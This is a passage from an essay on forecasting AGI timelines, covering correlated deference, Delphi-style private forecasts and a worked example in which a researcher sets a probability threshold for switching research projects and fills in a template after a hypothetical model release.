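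Suppose a researcher gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance, and then three colleagues say they think it is likely. Assume each opinion, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the colleagues reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 8 and the researcher should move to 67%. If all three got their view from the same podcast, the combined ratio is still 2 and the researcher should move only to 33%.

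A commenter on Clarke's post traced one such chain in 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, because smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who said the claim came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later, so deferring worked out, but the dozen people's agreement had added almost no evidence beyond Hassabis's own claim.

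Shared news has the same effect even when nobody defers, because a flaw in one evaluation can mislead everyone who read it.

Groups can reduce the problem by collecting private forecasts before anyone speaks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback from the group and answer again over several rounds. A research team could do a simple version in half an hour. Everyone submits a probability and a reason, the organiser shows all of them without names, and everyone submits again after a discussion. The first round shows how much people disagreed before the most senior person spoke. The forecasts still won't be independent if everyone has read the same report.

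Researchers should still defer when others know more, but they can keep two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views. One reader of Ord's post usually states a probability close to the first to avoid "deference cascades". The second is better for the researcher's own decisions.

### Changing a forecast without changing a project

A forecast should respond to all the evidence, but researchers can reasonably keep working on a project until another would be better. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. In early 2026, he gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Even if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book would keep 80% of its expected value. One reader of his post gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If that automation would also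 make the book worthless, the book would keep only half.

Suppose a researcher, Elena, can spend the next ten years either on five two-year projects, such as testing tools for monitoring AI systems, or on one ten-year project to build a new research field. She values each short project at 1 and the long one at 10. For simplicity, she assumes that a project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it is finished, and that the chance of AGI is spread evenly over the ten years.

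If an alignment researcher gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, her five short projects have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% chance of finishing before it arrives. If each is worth 1 when finished, their combined expected value is 3.5. A long project worth 10, with a 50% chance of finishing in time, has an expected value of 5.

| Chance of AGI within ten years | Five two-year projects | One ten-year project |
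|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 71% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Elena's threshold is about 71%. Raising her estimate from 50% to 60% is a large revision, but it shouldn't change her choice. Going from 70% to 73% crosses the threshold, but the short projects would then be only about 4% better, which may not justify switching. The threshold rises once she has started the long project. Four years in, she should abandon it only if she thinks AGI has at least an 88% chance of arriving in the remaining six.

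Her other assumptions matter at least as much as her forecast. If the long project is worth 6 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 33%. The timing of AGI also matters. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first two years and a 70% chance within ten. The short projects are then worth 2 and the long one 3, because AGI in the first two years would make both worthless. With that forecast, she should look for projects she can finish in months.

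People also disagree about whether work that produces results early deserves extra weight. The same reader of Ord's post thinks most people should focus on early AGI, because those scenarios are riskier, fewer people are preparing for them, and the work will usually still be useful if AGI comes late. Ord thinks people already working on AI risk may focus on early AGI too much. Elena's decision could depend on who is right. If her first short project is worth 3 because so few others are doing similar work, the short projects are worth 5.3 in total at a 50% chance of AGI, which is more than the long one.

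If Elena writes down her threshold in advance, she is also partly protected against the mistake Yudkowsky described. Several small revisions may take her past 71% without any of them feeling important, but with the threshold written down, she will still know to reconsider.

### A template for a model release

Elena starts the ten-year project in January 2027, when her probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 60%. In March, an imaginary company is about to release a new model. Outside testers will give it 100 research projects that each take a skilled person a month. The previous model completed 20 of them. Before the release, Elena writes down how likely she finds each result and what she would then believe:

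| Projects completed | Chance if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 | Chance if it doesn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| 25–40 | 55% | 50% | 62% |
| More than 40 | 30% | 15% | 75% |

Overall, she gives the three results a 23%, 53% and 24% chance, and the new probabilities average 60%, so her plan is consistent. The model completes 43 projects, and she fills in the rest of the page:

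| Entry | Elena's answer |
|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, assuming nobody deliberately slows development |
| Forecast before the release | 24% by the end of 2030; 60% by the end of 2036 |
| Planned forecast for this result | 75% by the end of 2036 |
| Other explanations | The company says it trained the model on similar projects, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 instead of 2 |
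| Change from new evidence | Up 9 points, to 69% |
| Change from new thinking | None |
| Change from deference | Up 1 point, to 70%; two colleagues she trusts say 80%, but both rely on the same test |
| Team's private forecasts before discussion | 45%, 60%, 69%, 80% and 80% |
| Threshold for changing projects | 71% |
| Decision | Continue the ten-year project |
| Next review | 30 April, or when the testers repeat the test with unfamiliar projects; if the score holds up, move to 75% and reconsider the project |
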